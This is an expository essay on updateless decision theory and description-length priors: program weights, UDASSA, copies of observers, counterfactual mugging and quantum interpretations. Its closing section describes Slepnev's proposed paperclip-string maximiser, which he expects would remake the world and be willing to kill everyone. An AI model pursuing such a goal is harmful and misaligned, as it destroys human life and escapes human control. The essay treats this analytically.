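The size of the advantage also depends on which weights we use. If coin flips determine the program, each program weighs 2^−L, where L is its actual length, and the factor of 2^700 is correct. But the formula for EU(f) with weights of 2^−K(P_i) uses the length of the shortest description of the program's text. We can describe the program with the list by describing the program with S and adding an instruction to run it, record what S returns, and replace S with the record. If that instruction takes 50 bits, the program with the list has a complexity of at most 1,350 bits, although its text is 2,000 bits long. The advantage of S then shrinks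 from 2^700 to at most 2^50, however many choices there are. With only 200 choices, the program with the list still outweighs the program with S by a factor of about 2^100. Under these weights, a complete definition can outweigh a list of its own agent's outputs by at most a constant factor, but the list can outweigh the definition by much more.

A UDT agent can ignore the world with the list when comparing its options, because that world doesn't depend on S. Every entry may match what S returns, but if S returned something else on its seventeenth call, the seventeenth entry would stay the same and only the world that runs S would change. This holds even in the case of 200 choices, where the list is about 10^30 times heavier.

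It isn't always easy to tell a stored answer from a calculated one. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010; Slepnev's LessWrong username) lists a problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The predictor can reason that such an agent will simulate it, treat the prediction as settled, and take both boxes. So it predicts two-boxing, and the agent gets only $1,000. Nesov replied in the thread that the predictor is then "a rock" that doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and that the problem just stipulates an unfavourable rock. Dai disagreed in the same thread thirteen years later, saying that the predictor, unlike a rock, reaches its answer by thinking about how the agent works.

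The two were in effect describing different programs with the same output. One stores the prediction "both boxes" in a single bit, while the other contains a reasoner and some account of the agent, and may be hundreds of bits longer. Gary Drescher, another participant, accepted that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision in the sense UDT then used, but questioned whether that was the right sense for making decisions.

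A list's contents can also depend on the agent. In the dispute about keeping agents out of world programs, one participant granted that a lookup table doesn't depend on the agent, but pointed out that the process that produced the table might. The weights 2^−K(P_i) are an odd example of this. The program with the list has a description of 1,350 bits only because those are the answers S gives. If S gave other answers, a different list would have the short description and the extra weight. Dai's separable formula treats each w_i as a fixed number, so it doesn't count this change in weight as a consequence of the agent's choice.

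### Predictors that already contain the agent

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, uses S in two places. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S and takes $100 from the agent's balance if S agrees to pay. If it lands tails, the program passes S to a function called Omega_Predict and adds $10,000 if the function returns a prediction that S would have paid. The program's text needs to include the code of S only once, because it can then refer to S by name.

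Suppose a template with a predictor takes 1,000 bits, the copy of S that the predictor examines takes another 300, and the player's own algorithm still has to be specified. If the player is also S, the program can refer to the copy it already contains, which takes perhaps 10 bits and brings the total to 1,310. If the player runs an unrelated algorithm of 250 bits, the total is 1,550. The world where the player is S then has 2^240 (about 2 × 10^72) times the weight of the other, even though S is the longer algorithm.

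The saving also means that a stored list of raw choices takes as many bits as S at 10 choices instead of 300. Very simple players can still take fewer bits than S. If "always take both boxes" takes 5 bits, a world with that player has 32 times the weight of the world where the player is S.

Unlike the factor of 2^700, the advantage over the unrelated algorithm doesn't depend on counting wasteful programs at their full length. If the 250 bits can't be compressed and share no information with the rest of the text, no description of the whole will avoid the need for them.

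But reuse shortens only the description of the player. The program already includes 300 bits for the predictor's copy of S, and a similar world with no predictor and a very simple player would have more weight than either of these. Once a world contains a predictor of S, completing it by making the player S takes few extra bits.

Logical dependence alone doesn't make the second copy short to describe. Suppose the predictor runs S′, a differently written version of S. If S′ is just S with the variables renamed, a short instruction converts one into the other, and the second copy adds little length. If somebody wrote S′ independently, there may be no short way to get S from it, and the world's program has to include both in full. The player's choice and the prediction are as tightly linked as before, but the longer program gives the world much less weight. The same applies to Nesov's world2(),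 which always returns the same payoff as world() but might be far longer.

### Getting the agent for free

The code of S would cost nothing if we measured every length with S already available. The chain rule gives the size of the effect. Let S* be the shortest program that outputs S. For a world program W,

$$K(W,S) = K(S) + K(W \mid S^*) + O(1)$$

where O(1) is an error of at most a constant number of bits. This is the earlier chain rule in another form. Having S* amounts to having S together with the number K(S), since running S* produces S, and counting its bits gives K(S). In the other direction, anyone with S and K(S) can run all programs of that length in parallel until one of them outputs S.

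Describing the pair in the opposite order gives K(W) + K(S | W*), and setting the two expressions equal shows how many bits W saves when S is free:

$$K(W) - K(W \mid S^*) = K(S) - K(S \mid W^*) + O(1)$$

The right-hand side is the information W and S share, written I(W:S). A world saves nothing if it has nothing in common with S, all 300 bits if it has the code of S in plain view, and something in between if it contains S in a place that is hard to specify. Here are three imaginary worlds, with constants ignored.

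| World | Ordinary length | Length with S free |
|---|---|---|
| S written out in the program | 1,300 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Nothing to do with S | 1,100 bits | 1,100 bits |
| Physics that produces S, at a place that takes 250 bits to specify | 1,200 bits | 1,150 bits |

By ordinary length, the world with S written out is the lightest of the three, 2^200 times lighter than the unrelated world. With S free, it becomes the heaviest. A complete definition can therefore also outweigh one without the agent, but this doesn't affect the decision, because the unrelated world drops out of EU(f) in any case. Two worlds that both have S written out save the same 300 bits, so their ratio doesn't change. The change relative to the physical world does matter, because both worlds depend on S, and the one with S written out goes from being 2^100 times lighter to being 2^150 times heavier.

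The mathematics allows an agent to favour itself like this. Making S available without counting its length amounts to choosing a universal machine with S built in, and the invariance theorem applies to that machine as it does to any other, with a constant of about 300 bits. UDT also allows it, since the theory can run on any prior, as cousin_it points out.

Strangely, though, two agents with the same utility function can then disagree about practically everything that affects both their worlds. Suppose two 1,300-bit worlds differ only in the agent whose code they contain. One contains S, and the other contains R, an equally long algorithm with the same utility function but completely unrelated code. An outside observer using ordinary lengths would give the two worlds equal weight. With S built into the machine, S's world gets 2^300 times the weight of R's, so S would sacrifice almost anything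 in R's world for the slightest gain in its own. R, with its own code built in, would do the reverse.

The programmer is in a worse position, because Dai asked what S should be, and someone answering that must choose among several candidates. If the programmer judges each candidate by weights that leave its own code out of the description length, the totals are on different scales. A common prior would avoid this, but it can't leave out the code of whichever algorithm wins. An agent that leaves out its own code is also using its knowledge of which algorithm it is to reweight the worlds, which looks very much like the updating that UDT is supposed to do without.

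If the weights express how much an agent cares about each world, nobody can show that the agent is mistaken, since it may just care more about worlds where its code is easy to find. But that preference comes from the choice of machine, and an argument for giving shorter descriptions more weight doesn't support it.

### Controllers and the worlds they control

Shared information is also the subject of the closest published result. Engineers have long had a principle that a good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, tries to put this on an algorithmic footing by writing a world W and a controller R as one program. Both are deterministic machines that exchange signals for N steps, and the world's output over those steps is a string x. All the complexities below take N as known. The length of the combined description is

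$$K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) - I(W:R)$$

so the more the world and the controller have in common, the shorter it gets.

Ruffini's first theorem gives the probability of a pair (W,R) after updating the universal prior on x. For a pair that produces x, this probability is 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)), up to constant factors. Each extra bit in the pair's combined description halves it, and each extra bit of information shared by W and R doubles it if K(W) and K(R) stay fixed.

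His main theorem compares the output with the controller on and off. Let a be the complexity of the output with the controller on, let b be the complexity with it off, and let Δ = b − a. A working thermostat keeps the temperature in a regular pattern, for example, while an unheated room follows the weather, so Δ is positive. The theorem says that for some constant C,

$$P(W,R \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{I(W:R)} \cdot 2^{-\Delta}$$

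The world alone can produce the output of the "off" run, so K(W) is at least b. It follows that K(W,R) is at least b − I(W:R), with both bounds holding up to a constant. Substituting the second bound into the first theorem, with K(x) = a, gives the result. If switching on the controller reduces the output's complexity by 100 bits and the world and controller share 60 bits of information, the pair's probability is at most C × 2^−40, or about C × 10^−12.

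A third theorem uses the coding theorem to show that the universal prior gives the "on" output about 2^Δ times the weight of the "off" output. Ruffini takes this to mean that the controller behaves as if it were trying to make the output simple, though he adds that it need not calculate any complexities.

The main theorem limits the probability of each individual pair. Ruffini also claims that the total probability of all pairs whose shared information falls k or more bits short of Δ is at most a constant times 2^−k, and the journal version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), repeats the claim. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because there may be an enormous number of such pairs. For example, a world might print 1,000 zeros if the controller's first signal is 1, and otherwise print a stored string of 1,000 random bits. A controller that always sends 1 takes only a few bits to describe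 and shares almost no information with the stored string, yet Δ is close to 1,000. Each such pair is extremely improbable, as the theorem requires, but there are 2^1000 possible strings, and together these pairs keep a share of the probability that doesn't shrink as the output gets longer.

Ruffini warns that a simple output doesn't prove that the world and the controller share information, since each might be simple separately. His theorems also compare only pairs that already have a controller, so they don't compare a world that has its controller with the same world left incomplete. Filling the gap can't make the description shorter by more than a constant, because a description of W and R together becomes a description of W if we add a short instruction to ignore R. K(W,R) is therefore at least K(W) minus a constant. If R is a separate component that plugs into W, then the same world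 with a controller that does nothing has at least about as much weight.

### When physics supplies the agent

The bound on K(W,R) assumes that the world's program makes sense without its controller. If simple physics generates the agent, the world's program can't be separated from the controller in this way.

Suppose a 500-bit program specifies some laws and a simple starting state, perhaps for a grid in the Game of Life, and after a very long run, evolution produces a structure that computes the same function as S. The 300-bit code of S appears nowhere in the program, so it adds nothing to the program's length. A program that leaves S out and keeps everything else must also specify where S is in the history, which might take 200 bits, and what should happen there instead, which might take another 50. The edited world takes 750 bits, and its weight is 2^250 times smaller than that of the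 complete one. Replacing S with a list of stored choices would not help, since the program would need the same 200 bits to specify where the choices go.

The agent might even be more complex than its world. The program for the universe (500 bits) and the place where S appears (200 bits) together describe S, so K(S) can't be much more than 700 bits. But it could be 650, which is more than the 500 bits needed to describe the world.

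This doesn't contradict the result about templates. The universe with a gap in place of S represents every way to fill the gap, including the original universe, so the whole set weighs at least as much as the original. But here, as with the million zeros, describing the gap takes more bits than leaving the text whole.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses similar reasoning to compare programs that output what a particular person types. A program that simulates the entire universe is probably simpler than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe has simpler initial conditions. But simulating the universe takes vastly more computation, so Schmidhuber's speed prior, which penalizes computation time, could reverse both this comparison and the one between the complete and the edited universe.

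This seems to be the best case for the claim that a complete definition can outweigh an incomplete one. It needs no stored data, no predictor and no special treatment for S, and the advantage remains if we weight programs by 2^−K(P_i). It also fits the usual picture of how people came to exist. But it assumes that the physics is simple and that S arises from it. If S had to be written into the starting state, its bits would again add to the description length.

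Dai has applied the idea to worlds inside other worlds, in a comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He imagines two deterministic universes, Predictoria and Adversaria, with the same laws of physics but possibly different starting conditions. The inhabitants of Adversaria have colonised their universe and run a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. Dai compares the lengths of the shortest programs and argues that each reconstruction should have roughly the same weight as the real Predictoria. A program that locates a reconstruction within Adversaria doesn't need a separate copy of Predictoria's starting conditions, since Adversaria's history produces the reconstruction. It does need to specify where in that history the reconstruction is. A UDT agent's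 world programs don't need this extra information because each one stands for a whole history.

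## Copies of the agent and places within a world

Singling out one person in a world's history takes extra bits. Dai proposed a theory on the everything-list in the late 1990s, long before UDT, in which those bits help determine how likely you are to be that person.

### A weight for each experience

UDASSA stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", Finney's (2005) summary of the theory in *UD + ASSA*. It concerns observer-moments, which are moments of an observer's consciousness too short for any perceptible change. If we encode such a moment as a string of bits, perhaps by scanning a brain, the universal prior gives that string a weight. Under the self-selection assumption, you should think of your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with chances proportional to these weights.

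In his *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney suspects that moments like ours get most of their weight from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out an observer in it. If generating the universe takes 500 bits and finding the observer takes another 200, the weight is about 2^−700. An observer in the same universe who takes 203 bits to find has an eighth of that weight.

Paul Christiano reached the same theory in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011). People usually choose a universe by its simplicity and then count the beings in it who share their experiences. Christiano instead applied the simplicity prior to the experiences themselves. He later added a note that his idea was exactly the same as UDASSA. Dai commented that UDASSA had been his own main approach until he gave it up in favour of UDT.

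UDASSA has the advantage of handling infinite universes. If there are infinitely many copies of you, nobody can give them equal probabilities, but most of them are in places that take many bits to specify, so the total weight of all the copies is finite.

A commenter objected that the theory favours solipsism. A universe plus an observer's address determines the observer's mental state, so the shortest description of the mental state alone should be no longer than the shortest description of the universe and address. Christiano agreed that only the mental state matters, but thought the shortest way to describe it was through the universe, because writing out a brain directly would take far more bits than giving simple laws and an address. The commenter doubted that the address would be short. In a library of all possible books, for example, giving a book's position takes as much information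 as copying out the book. The commenter acknowledged that neither of them had offered much justification.

The wiki page *UDASSA* describes some odd consequences. If a program finds people by their coordinates, the weight assigned to a person may change as they walk across a park, even though walking doesn't make anyone feel more or less real. If a computer simulates a brain in encrypted form and the only copy of the decryption key is in another galaxy, a program that extracts the mind has to find both the computer and the key. If each takes 200 bits to find, the mind has 2^−200 times the weight it would have without the encryption.

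Christiano liked how UDASSA dealt with a puzzle about simulated minds. Suppose a computer two atoms thick is simulating a person, and someone splits it into two computers, each one atom thick, that both continue the simulation. It's hard to say when one mind became two. But if the thick computer takes 200 bits to find and each half takes 201, the halves have a combined weight of 2 × 2^−201 = 2^−200, so the split doesn't change the total weight. This also means that a person on a thin computer counts for half as much as the same person on a thick one. Dai asked Christiano whether someone in a simulation would really be indifferent between moving to the thinner computer and tossing a coin to decide whether the simulation should end.

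### Ninety-one copies and one family

UDT does not use the observer's address. McAllister's formula for a policy's value has no term for the chance of being a particular observer.

Two years before he published UDT, Dai (2007) explained in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* why he preferred to weigh outcomes. He imagines that a mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and is running you as a simulation. You can't escape, but you can win financial support for your spouse and children. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and you have to guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. The simulations are identical and deterministic, so every copy gives the same answer.

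| Die | Possible worlds | Copies of you, in total | Worlds where "yes" helps the family | Worlds where "no" helps the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 91 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Dai would answer "no", because his family then gets the money in nine times as many worlds. "Yes" seems better if you are equally likely to be any of the 100 copies, because the probability that the die landed on 0 is then 0.91.

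UDT gives the same answer. Each of the ten worlds has a weight of 0.1, so if the family's support is worth one unit, "yes" is worth 0.1 and "no" is worth 0.9. All the copies have the same memories, so the agent's algorithm receives the same input in each copy, and the policy specifies one answer for all of them. The 90 extra copies don't change the utility of any world.

But someone who accepts the figure of 0.91 can also answer "no". A commenter on *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, where Dai reposted the argument, pointed out that the family gets the money once per universe, not once per copy. So if the die landed on 0, each copy should take credit for only 1/91 of the benefit. For a copy that doesn't know which one it is, "yes" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01, while "no" is worth 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. The ratio is 1 to 9, as in UDT.

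In the original thread, Stathis Papaioannou objected that the example is lopsided because the scientist copies you but not your family. If the scientist also copied your family 90 times, and you cared about every copy equally, "yes" would be worth 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 and "no" would be worth 0.9. A UDT agent with those values would answer "yes". If it thought, like Matolcsi's Beauty with her repeated chocolate, that identical experiences add no value, it would still answer "no". In UDT, then, the utility function determines how much the number of copies matters.

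Finney suggested letting the copies run for hours or days until they had become 91 different people. He found it compelling that you would then probably be in the larger group, but thought you would still ignore that probability and answer "no" for your family's sake. He concluded that the thought experiment was flawed, because people would make the same choice even when the probability seemed well founded. Dai instead asked why we should bother with the probability if we end up ignoring it anyway.

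### The cost of picking out a copy

UDASSA may not give a probability of 0.91. Another commenter on Dai's repost argued that if the die lands on 0, a description of your experience also has to specify which copy you are. With 91 copies, this takes log₂ 91, or about 6.5 bits. Each copy then has 1/91 of the weight of a copy that is alone in its world, so the 91 copies together weigh as much as one lone copy, and the probability of a 0 is 0.1.

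This assumes that a lone copy is cheaper to find. If a program can ask for "the only simulation in this universe", the lone copy needs no further label, and the others each need a number. But a program that uses coordinates might need 200 bits for the lone copy and 200 bits for each of the 91, in which case the probability is 0.91 after all. If each of the 91 copies costs three extra bits, the probability is

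$$\frac{91 \times 2^{-3}}{91 \times 2^{-3} + 9} \approx 0.56$$

Finney and Christiano would probably have favoured the higher figures. Finney's summary includes the rule that "copies count", even exact ones, and Christiano expected that running a simulation twice would generally double the weight of its experiences.

The same uncertainty affects Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. As *UDASSA* explains, if all three wakings take the same number of bits to specify, her probability of heads is 1/3. But suppose the program uses one bit to specify how the coin landed and, only after tails, a second bit to specify the day. The waking after heads then has a weight of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, so her probability of heads is 1/2.

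Dai's example therefore doesn't show that UDASSA gives the wrong probability, or that anyone who believes it must answer "yes", but his point about decisions still holds. The family is better off in nine worlds out of ten if you answer "no", whether it takes 0, 3 or 6.5 bits to specify an extra copy, and you can know this without calculating how likely you are to be any particular person. Dai thinks UDASSA appeals to us because nobody has yet been able to copy a mind. Without copying, the weight of your own experience is strictly proportional to the weight of the outcomes that depend on you, so it makes no difference which one you use.

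Someone might still want to know what they are about to see, even if no decision depends on it. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) builds an approach to physics around this question. In Müller's story, a dying patient has paid a company to scan him and simulate him on a computer, and he asks whether he will really wake up there. The doctor calls this a non-question, since they both know what will happen to the body and the computer. Müller disagrees, and uses algorithmic information theory to look for an answer that no outside observer could check. He also claims that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain (a brain that random fluctuations assemble for a moment), however many exist.

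UDASSA is of limited help with the patient's question because it gives weights to separate moments without linking them into one person's life. Suppose somebody copies you, and later copies the copy. As Dai told Christiano, the theory doesn't determine whether you should expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3. UDT doesn't either, but a UDT agent doesn't need that probability to make decisions.

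### How much a moment counts

UDT leaves location bits out of its world programs, but they can re-enter through its utility function. A world's utility depends on its whole history, and an agent that cares about the parts of a history separately must decide how much each part counts. For example, if a history contains infinitely many families and the agent values each one equally, the total will usually be infinite, and the agent can't use it to compare policies. One solution is to give less weight to the parts that take more bits to find.

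Dai suggested this in a comment that Kosoy quotes in the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. He said that slices of time within a universe have different measures, and that if he values them independently, these measures limit how much utility each can have for him. He imagined a universe that ends at time TREE(100), a number far larger than a googolplex (10^(10^100)). A moment before time googolplex has far more weight than a random moment in that universe, because a random time takes many more bits to specify.

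Yudkowsky could "sort of buy" that simple universes are more real, but he found it very suspicious that later events should be less real just because they take more information to locate. He could see why a prior for forming beliefs would have this form, but not why reality would have it too, unless people were mistaking a feature of their own thinking for a feature of the world. Dai replied that description length doesn't seem to be just a feature of minds, given results such as the invariance theorem, though he was far from satisfied with his own answer.

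Another commenter suggested that small structures might gain weight because they occur inside larger ones. In a large random graph, a particular pattern of 7 points and 18 lines occurs more often than one of 100 points and 2,475 lines. If every structure had an equal share of reality, the small pattern would also benefit from the shares of all the graphs that contain it. But there are infinitely many structures, so the earlier objection to equal weights applies here too.

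Kosoy's construction gives a more exact version of this idea. She thought Dai was adding the weights on time slices by hand, when they follow automatically from a measure on program outputs. Given a program that outputs a history, we can write a second program that runs the first and discards everything before time s. The second program is longer by about K(s) bits, the number of bits it takes to describe s, so the shifted history has at least about 2^−K(s) times the weight of the original.

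A utility function that cares mostly about the beginning of a history will therefore care about time s as well, since s is the beginning of the shifted one. Let γ(n) be the amount that the original utility function counts the moment n steps after the start. Ignoring constants, the shifted histories give moment t an effective weight of

$$D(t) = \sum_{s=0}^{t} 2^{-K(s)}\,\gamma(t-s)$$

The term with s = t is 2^−K(t) × γ(0), so however quickly γ falls, D(t) can't be much smaller than 2^−K(t).

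If γ halves at every step, for example, moment 1,000 originally counts for 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. But the number 1,000 takes only 19 bits in the self-delimiting code with the leading 1s, so the effective weight is at least about 2^−19, or one in 500,000. Moment 1,000,000 takes 31 bits, so its weight is at least about one in two billion. A UDT agent that seems to care only about the near future would therefore still care a good deal about the distant future. Kosoy thinks 2^−K(t) falls more slowly than any computable discount with a finite total. The earlier ceiling on computable weights supports this, because it implies that 2^−K(t) never drops below some fixed fraction of such a discount.

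The effective weights of moments don't fall steadily over time, because some large numbers have short descriptions. A typical number near 10^100 takes over 300 bits to describe, but 10^100 itself takes very few, so the moment numbered 10^100 and those just after it count for much more than most moments with similarly large numbers.

Kosoy didn't find it suspicious that hard-to-find events should count for less. She said that without some penalty for remote places, Boltzmann brains would dominate an agent's utility. Dai agreed that a penalty was needed but asked why it should be based on description length. He wasn't sure that he should care much more about a moment 3^^^3 seconds after the beginning than about a random moment of similar age. Other weights would also keep the total finite. For example, an agent could weight moment t by 1/t², which falls steadily and doesn't favor round numbers.

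If the weights express how much an agent cares, Yudkowsky's objection becomes a moral one. It seems unfair that somebody's suffering should matter less because its date takes longer to describe. Kosoy's derivation shows how such a preference arises, but doesn't justify the preference to anyone who hasn't accepted both her measure and her utility function.

It also depends on counting only what a program outputs, an assumption Dai questioned. He said that if the hidden computations count too, the agent cares much less about the output. Suppose a program computes a million moments, discards them, outputs the next ten and stops. Those ten moments are its whole output but only about 0.001% of what it computes.

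A program that discards the beginning of a history but prints the rest forever still computes the same moments as the original program, and the history still begins at the same point. A utility function defined over the whole computation, as Dai's was in 2009, can therefore discount from the true beginning in both cases. Shifting the output no longer gives moment t extra weight, and location bits affect the agent's choice only if its utility function already includes them.

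## How the weights change decisions

The weights on whole worlds can reverse a decision even when the utility function is as simple as a bank balance. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent's choice costs it money in one world and earns it money in another, so the best choice depends on how much weight each world gets.

### Counterfactual mugging with unequal weights

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent starts with $100 and can give it up if a fair coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, a predictor called Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have given up the $100 after heads.

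Suppose the agent learns that the coin landed heads. In this world, paying only loses $100, because the $10,000 goes to the agent in the tails world. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule gives the tails world a probability of zero and keeps its money. Dai's agent compares policies, giving each world a weight of 0.5. If its policy is to refuse, it has $100 in both worlds, an average of $100. If its policy is to pay, it has nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, so it pays.

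Weights based on description length are not necessarily equal. JGWeissman, a commenter on cousin_it's explanation of UDT, pointed out that we assume equal weights only because we see no reason to expect one of the two worlds to have a shorter description. We are using our uncertainty about the universal prior in place of the prior itself.

Let w_H and w_T be the weights of the heads and tails worlds. If Omega never makes a mistake and utility is linear in money, paying is better when

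$$10{,}000\,w_T > 100\,w_H$$

so the heads world has to weigh less than 100 times as much as the tails world. If the tails world's description is d bits longer, the ratio is 2^d, and paying is better as long as d is below log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Here is the value of paying, on a scale where the tails world has a weight of 1.

| Extra bits in the tails world | Weight of the heads world | Gain from paying, minus cost |
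|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 |
| 3 | 8 | 10,000 − 800 = 9,200 |
| 6 | 64 | 10,000 − 6,400 = 3,600 |
| 7 | 128 | 10,000 − 12,800 = −2,800 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000 − 102,400 = −92,400 |

The agent should pay at six extra bits and refuse at seven. Paying is even better if the tails world has the shorter description.

The threshold rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the stakes. A prize of $1,000,000 would raise it only to 13.3 bits. If the tails world needed an extra 300 bits, perhaps because it had to include a second algorithm as long as S, the prize would have to be about 2 × 10^92 dollars.

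The threshold also depends on Omega's accuracy and the agent's utility function. If Omega is right with probability p whichever policy the agent has, the threshold is log₂(100(2p − 1)), which is 6.32 bits for p = 0.9 and 5.64 bits for p = 0.75. With equal weights, paying is better whenever p is above 0.505. If the agent starts with $1,000 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, the threshold is only about 4.5 bits with a perfect predictor.

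Seven bits is a very small difference between two universal machines. Dai writes both worlds as one program, P, which takes the result of the coin toss as an argument. One machine might encode "heads" in one bit and "tails" in eight, and an agent using that machine would refuse to pay. If the codes were swapped, the agent would pay.

### When evidence makes up for the choice of machine

In prediction, people usually answer worries about the choice of machine by saying that its effect fades as evidence accumulates. Sterkenburg (2026) proves one version of this in *Solomonoff Induction*. A mixture predictor combines a list of predictors, with a weight w(i) on the i-th. The loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. On every finite sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the i-th predictor by at most −log₂ w(i), because the mixture's probability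 for the sequence is a sum that includes w(i) times the i-th predictor's probability.

If a change of machine cuts a predictor's weight from 2^−50 to 2^−70, the limit on the mixture's extra loss rises from 50 bits to 70. Over a million predictions, 70 bits averages 0.00007 bits each, so the change hardly matters in the long run.

A UDT agent can get the same benefit without updating its weights. Suppose it bets at even odds on each toss of a bent coin. Law A gives heads a probability of 3/4, and law B gives it 1/4. Each law covers many deterministic worlds, one for every possible sequence of tosses. Law B's description on the agent's machine happens to be ten bits shorter than law A's, so law B has 1,024 times the weight of law A.

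Now consider the policy's entry for an input of h heads and t tails. Only worlds in which the tosses begin with that sequence affect the choice of entry. Law A's share of their weight, divided by law B's, is

$$\frac{1}{1024}\cdot\frac{(3/4)^h(1/4)^t}{(1/4)^h(3/4)^t} = \frac{3^{\,h-t}}{1024}$$

This passes 1 when there have been seven more heads than tails, since 3^7 = 2,187. If law A is true, that takes about 14 tosses on average. The machine's bias leads the agent to make a few bad bets, but after that the likelihoods (the probabilities the two laws give to the observed tosses) outweigh it.

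This works because the agent can choose the best output for each input separately. In counterfactual mugging it can't, since what it returns after heads also determines what it receives after tails. Suppose the agent sees heads and then checks the coin a thousand times. A Bayesian would rule out the tails world. But if Omega predicts what the agent would do after all those checks, a policy of paying at that point still earns $10,000 in the tails world, which keeps its original weight. The evidence doesn't change the 128 to 1 ratio that made the agent refuse, or the equal weights that would have made it pay.

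The commenter Vaniver complained to cousin_it that a blackjack player shouldn't have to think about the cards he drew in other universes. cousin_it replied that he doesn't have to, because his decision with these cards has no effect on what he would do with others. Vaniver answered that this is harmless only if it takes no effort to check that a decision has no such effects. cousin_it gave an everyday case that resembles counterfactual mugging. Retaliating against a bully can be worthwhile even at great harm to yourself, because bullies who expect it leave alone the versions of you they would otherwise have attacked. He admitted that real bullies choose their victims in a different, entirely causal way.

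The distinction helps with the dispute over the factor of 2^K in the comments on Kosoy's 2015 post. Kosoy told a commenter that the factor, like a change of universal machine, becomes negligible for an agent with a lot of evidence. The commenter answered that no evidence can correct utilities, and later added that an agent with partial information always has infinitely many worlds left in which some silly action would be a good idea, and that an encoding can give those worlds extra weight.

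Kosoy's reply is right about problems like the bent coin, in which the worlds that the encoding favours eventually produce different inputs. It doesn't cover counterfactual mugging. It also doesn't cover two worlds that always give the agent the same inputs, because no evidence can change their relative weight.

### Physical theories with the same predictions

cousin_it describes a button that hurts a person in a sealed box. The laws of physics might contain a local exception that spares the person, and nobody outside could tell. He says that in UDT there is no fact about which laws are correct, but you should still leave the button alone, because pressing it hurts the person in the universes with simpler laws, which have more weight. If the exception takes 40 bits to describe, those universes have about a trillion times the weight of the ones where the person is safe.

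He and JGWeissman applied the same reasoning to quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. On the Copenhagen interpretation, as they discuss it, the quantum state collapses at each measurement and only one outcome occurs. JGWeissman suggested that there is one many-worlds universe and a separate single-world universe for every sequence of ways the state could collapse. He concluded that the reasoning still favors many-worlds. cousin_it agreed that under UDT with a simplicity prior, we should act as if many-worlds were true whenever the two interpretations differ in their moral consequences.

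Five days earlier, in *A note on the description complexity of physical theories*, cousin_it had argued that the interpretations are equally complex. Because they make the same testable predictions, he regarded them as one hypothesis, so description length was no reason to prefer either. The two positions are compatible. For a predictor, theories with the same predictions are interchangeable, but a UDT agent's utility depends on a world's whole history, including branches the agent will never observe. He said his explanation of UDT came out of this tension between caring about physics only for its predictions and thinking that unobservable events can matter morally.

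If a single-world history contains n collapses, each with two equally likely outcomes, a program for that history has to list the outcomes. The list takes n bits, which divides the history's weight by 2^n. But there are 2^n such histories, so their total weight is the same as one history would have without the list. The many-worlds universe therefore outweighs all of them together by a factor of only 2^r, where r is the number of bits it takes to add a collapse rule to the laws.

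Even a small r can determine which option an agent chooses. Suppose an agent wants a library to survive somewhere in its universe and doesn't care how many branches it survives in. The agent can choose one of two plans.

| Plan | Value if many-worlds | Value if collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on a mathematical guess that is 80% likely to be right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rely on a quantum coin toss | 1 | 0.5 |

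The quantum plan gains 0.2 in the many-worlds universe and loses 0.3 on average in the collapse universes. It is better if many-worlds has more than 1.5 times the weight of all the collapse universes combined, which is true if r is above 0.585. A single bit is enough. (An agent that valued each branch by its quantum probability would give the quantum plan 0.5 on either interpretation, so the interpretations would have the same moral consequences and r wouldn't matter.)

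But another universal machine might have the collapse rule built in, and describing many-worlds would then take extra bits to switch that rule off. If the two theories make the same predictions, no experiment could correct this. The argument for acting as if many-worlds were true therefore requires a reason to prefer one machine to another. Nesov rejected the argument on different grounds, saying that the parts of UDT about computable worlds and the universal prior are wrong for most preferences, including human ones. cousin_it himself was still undecided about accepting UDT.

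### Controlling the universal prior

In *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011), Slepnev proposes an agent that tries to change the universal prior. Dai's agent needs a utility function over the histories of world programs, but nobody knows the true physics, and it seems very hard to detect people or even paperclips in the history of an arbitrary program. Slepnev suggests instead choosing a string of bits, such as a description of a paperclip's shape, and asking the agent to maximise that string's probability under the universal prior.

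The agent can affect the universal prior, even though it is a mathematical object, because the prior's definition refers to all programs and some of them run the agent. The agent can affect the output of these programs in the same way that Nesov's agent affected the output of a program without parameters. The weight of each program stays at 2^−L, but the agent affects which string some of the programs output, and so which strings receive their weight.

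For example, suppose a 1,000-bit program generates our universe. Somebody types the paperclip string A into a computer, and finding it there takes another 200 bits. This gives A a weight of at least 2^−1200. If the agent can also write A somewhere that takes only 50 bits to find, that copy contributes 2^−1050, which is 2^150 times as much. Slepnev expects that an AI with this goal and an internet connection would remake the world to look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. He thinks it would be as willing as AIXI to kill everyone, but probably wouldn't sabotage itself by mining its own processor for silicon.

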